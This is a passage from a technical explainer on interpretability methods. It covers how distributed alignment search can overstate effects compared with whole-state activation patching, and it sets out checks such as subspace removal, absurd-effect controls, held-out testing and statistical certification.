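Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the objective causes the excess by comparing cross-entropy with a squared error that penalises effects that are too large as well as too small. They began at the last layer's output at the last token, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. The experiment covered 1,168 combinations of task and model across 14 transformers with up to 32 billion parameters.

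When trained with cross-entropy, the learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the input in 1,103 combinations. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When training started from the same directions but used squared error, the median distance from the effect of replacing the input was only 3.0%.

Earlier in the network, patching the whole activation at one site usually produces only part of the total effect. In six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At about 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though patching the whole activation, alone or together with another site in the same layer, had no significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small.

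In this case, switching DAS to a squared error removed most of its excess over whole-state patching only when the target was the whole-state effect at the same site. When the target was the effect of replacing the entire input, DAS still exceeded whole-state patching at most sites. The improvement shows that the objective caused most of the excess, but it doesn't validate the direction, which was trained to match the whole-state effect.

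Much of the excess effect of DAS over whole-state patching comes from changes in attention. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's prompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to classify a film review ending in "I cherished it" as positive or negative. At the verb's site in layer 10, whole-state patching had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while DAS had 86%. When they held all later attention weights at their base values, the effect of DAS also fell to 9%. The learned direction had made later heads attend more to the verb. Across all sites, holding attention constant removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the whole-state effect.

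On CausalGym, a benchmark that scores interpretability methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, this lead is not evidence that DAS is better at locating variables.

### Activations the network would not normally produce

A learned direction may work by moving an activation outside its normal range, as with h2 in the three-value network. Similarly, the output of the MLP in GPT-2 small normally contained little information about the order of the names, but after the patch it contained a strong signal in the opposite direction.

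Comparing patched activations with normal ones can reveal such a departure, but cannot show whether it is harmful in Grant and colleagues' sense, meaning that it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs do not. An unfaithful intervention can also produce a normal-looking activation, because a parasite feature can move the activation to a place that the network reaches on other inputs. For instance, the patch from "woman" into "man" might produce an activation typical of a plural subject. Checking the size of the change is not enough either, because a patch along a single learned direction never changes an activation by more than whole-state patching would.

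Whole-state patching can also create unusual combinations of activations. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the activations at both words that express a review's sentiment. At two layers, this changed the answer about 1.2 times as much as replacing the entire input did.

### What each check can rule out

**Whole-state comparison.** The researcher replaces the whole activation at the same site, using the same pairs of inputs, and compares the effect with that of the learned direction. If the learned direction has a larger effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend attributing the difference to the direction and not counting it as further evidence about the site. If replacing the whole activation has no effect, they advise against concluding from the learned direction that the network uses the site.

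A wrong direction can still have an effect of the right size. In the three-value network, the false direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The comparison also requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable of interest. Replacing the whole activation for 27 + 64 with the one for 18 + 11 might produce 29, which would not be evidence about the carry. A better source would be 20 + 61 = 81, which has the same final digit and the same sum of tens digits as 27 + 64 but no carry.

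Comparing accuracies instead of effect sizes can hide that one method has a larger effect than the other, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has the same problem.

**Removing the subspace.** If a network needs a subspace for its normal behaviour, removing it should do more harm than removing a random one of the same size. This comparison can expose a false match, as in the carry experiment. But the network may still use a subspace whose removal does little harm, as with the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B. Removal also can't test a behaviour that the network lacks, such as making verbs agree with gender.

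Mapping the learned plane shows whether the direction that distinguishes the inputs is also the one that changes the answer. The map can expose a false match even when the accuracy and effect size are as expected. However, a network could store a variable along one direction and act on it along a perpendicular one, with later layers connecting the two. The map is also easy to interpret only in two dimensions.

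**Training for an absurd effect.** This control tests whether the method is too flexible for the task, as random networks do for more flexible maps. The carry maps failed it. If training fails to produce the absurd effects, the original match would be more credible, but this would not prove it, because the network may lack a direction that produces them.

Testing on held-out inputs can show that DAS has memorised details of its training examples. Makelov and colleagues found that memorisation was a risk when they trained DAS with few names. But their false MLP direction also worked with new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The review experiment in *Parasite Features* tested on new nouns and adjectives, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that excess effects often persisted on new inputs.

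**Statistical certification.** A score from a limited number of tests is only an estimate. Asiaee describes how to calculate how far it may be from the true average for the chosen kinds of input and intervention. If the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, and δ is the accepted risk of error, a simple margin is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5% risk of error, this requires 738 tests. The formula is not valid if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore gives intervals that remain valid at every stopping point, including versions that become narrower when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, certifying a result took 10 to 30 times fewer tests with these versions than with the simpler intervals. For example, it took 102 tests instead of 1,875 to certify that a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small recovers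 at least 90% of the normal behaviour on name completion.

The certificate applies only to the chosen distribution of interventions. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of an image classifier and compared the smaller network with the original under random swaps. The two networks agreed in 99% of tests when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

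Certification also cannot distinguish a real variable from a parasite feature. *Parasite Features* tested its carry maps on 1,000 additions, which gives a simple margin of 4.3 percentage points. Even the absurd maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, so they would pass a 90% threshold. Asiaee says that the method does not establish whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure.

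### Using the checks on an unfamiliar architecture

Most of these checks could be used on any network that permits interventions, though some depend on particular components.

| Check | What it requires | Likely difficulty in a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state comparison | Replacing everything at a site | Information may also travel through a memory outside the site |
| Removing the subspace | Changing part of an activation | Backup mechanisms may be unknown |
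| Mapping the learned plane | Many patched runs | The variable may need more than two dimensions |
| Training for an absurd effect | Gradients | Fast software may not provide them |
| Held-out inputs | New examples of the task | Researchers may not know what a false match exploits |
| Statistical certification | A score with fixed limits and a rule for choosing tests | None specific to the architecture |
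| Removing the disconnected part | A known matrix after the site | Later operations may be non-linear |
| Holding attention constant | Attention weights | The network may have none |

Whole-state comparison is a good place to start because it requires no training or gradients. It is most informative at a set of sites that all differences between the inputs must pass through. Replacing every activation in such a set must reproduce the source's answer exactly. In a transformer, the residual stream at every position of one layer forms such a set if the two inputs have the same length.

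In a recurrent model, if two texts have the same ending, the model's entire memory just before that ending is also a complete set. This includes the recurrent states of all layers, any earlier tokens that a convolution still uses and, in a hybrid model, the attention cache. If replacing all of these does not reproduce the source's answer, the researcher has overlooked part of the memory or made a software error. This test would be useful before running DAS on an architecture that nobody has studied.

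Researchers could adapt some checks that depend on transformer components to Mamba. A Mamba layer ends in a matrix, W_o, so they could test whether a direction just before it relies on dimensions that W_o maps to zero. They could also hold Mamba's gates at their base values as a rough substitute for holding attention constant. The experiments here do not show whether either test would work well, because the only language models tested were transformers.

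What counts as an illusion depends on how a researcher divides the network into parts. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the coordinates of their three-value network can make the false direction look like the one that carries the input, and the true direction look like a combination of a disconnected and a dormant one. In a transformer, they reject such a change of coordinates if it mixes activations from different components, because earlier research suggests that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs. A new architecture's code would also divide it into modules, but researchers would not yet know whether those modules correspond to meaningful steps in the computation.
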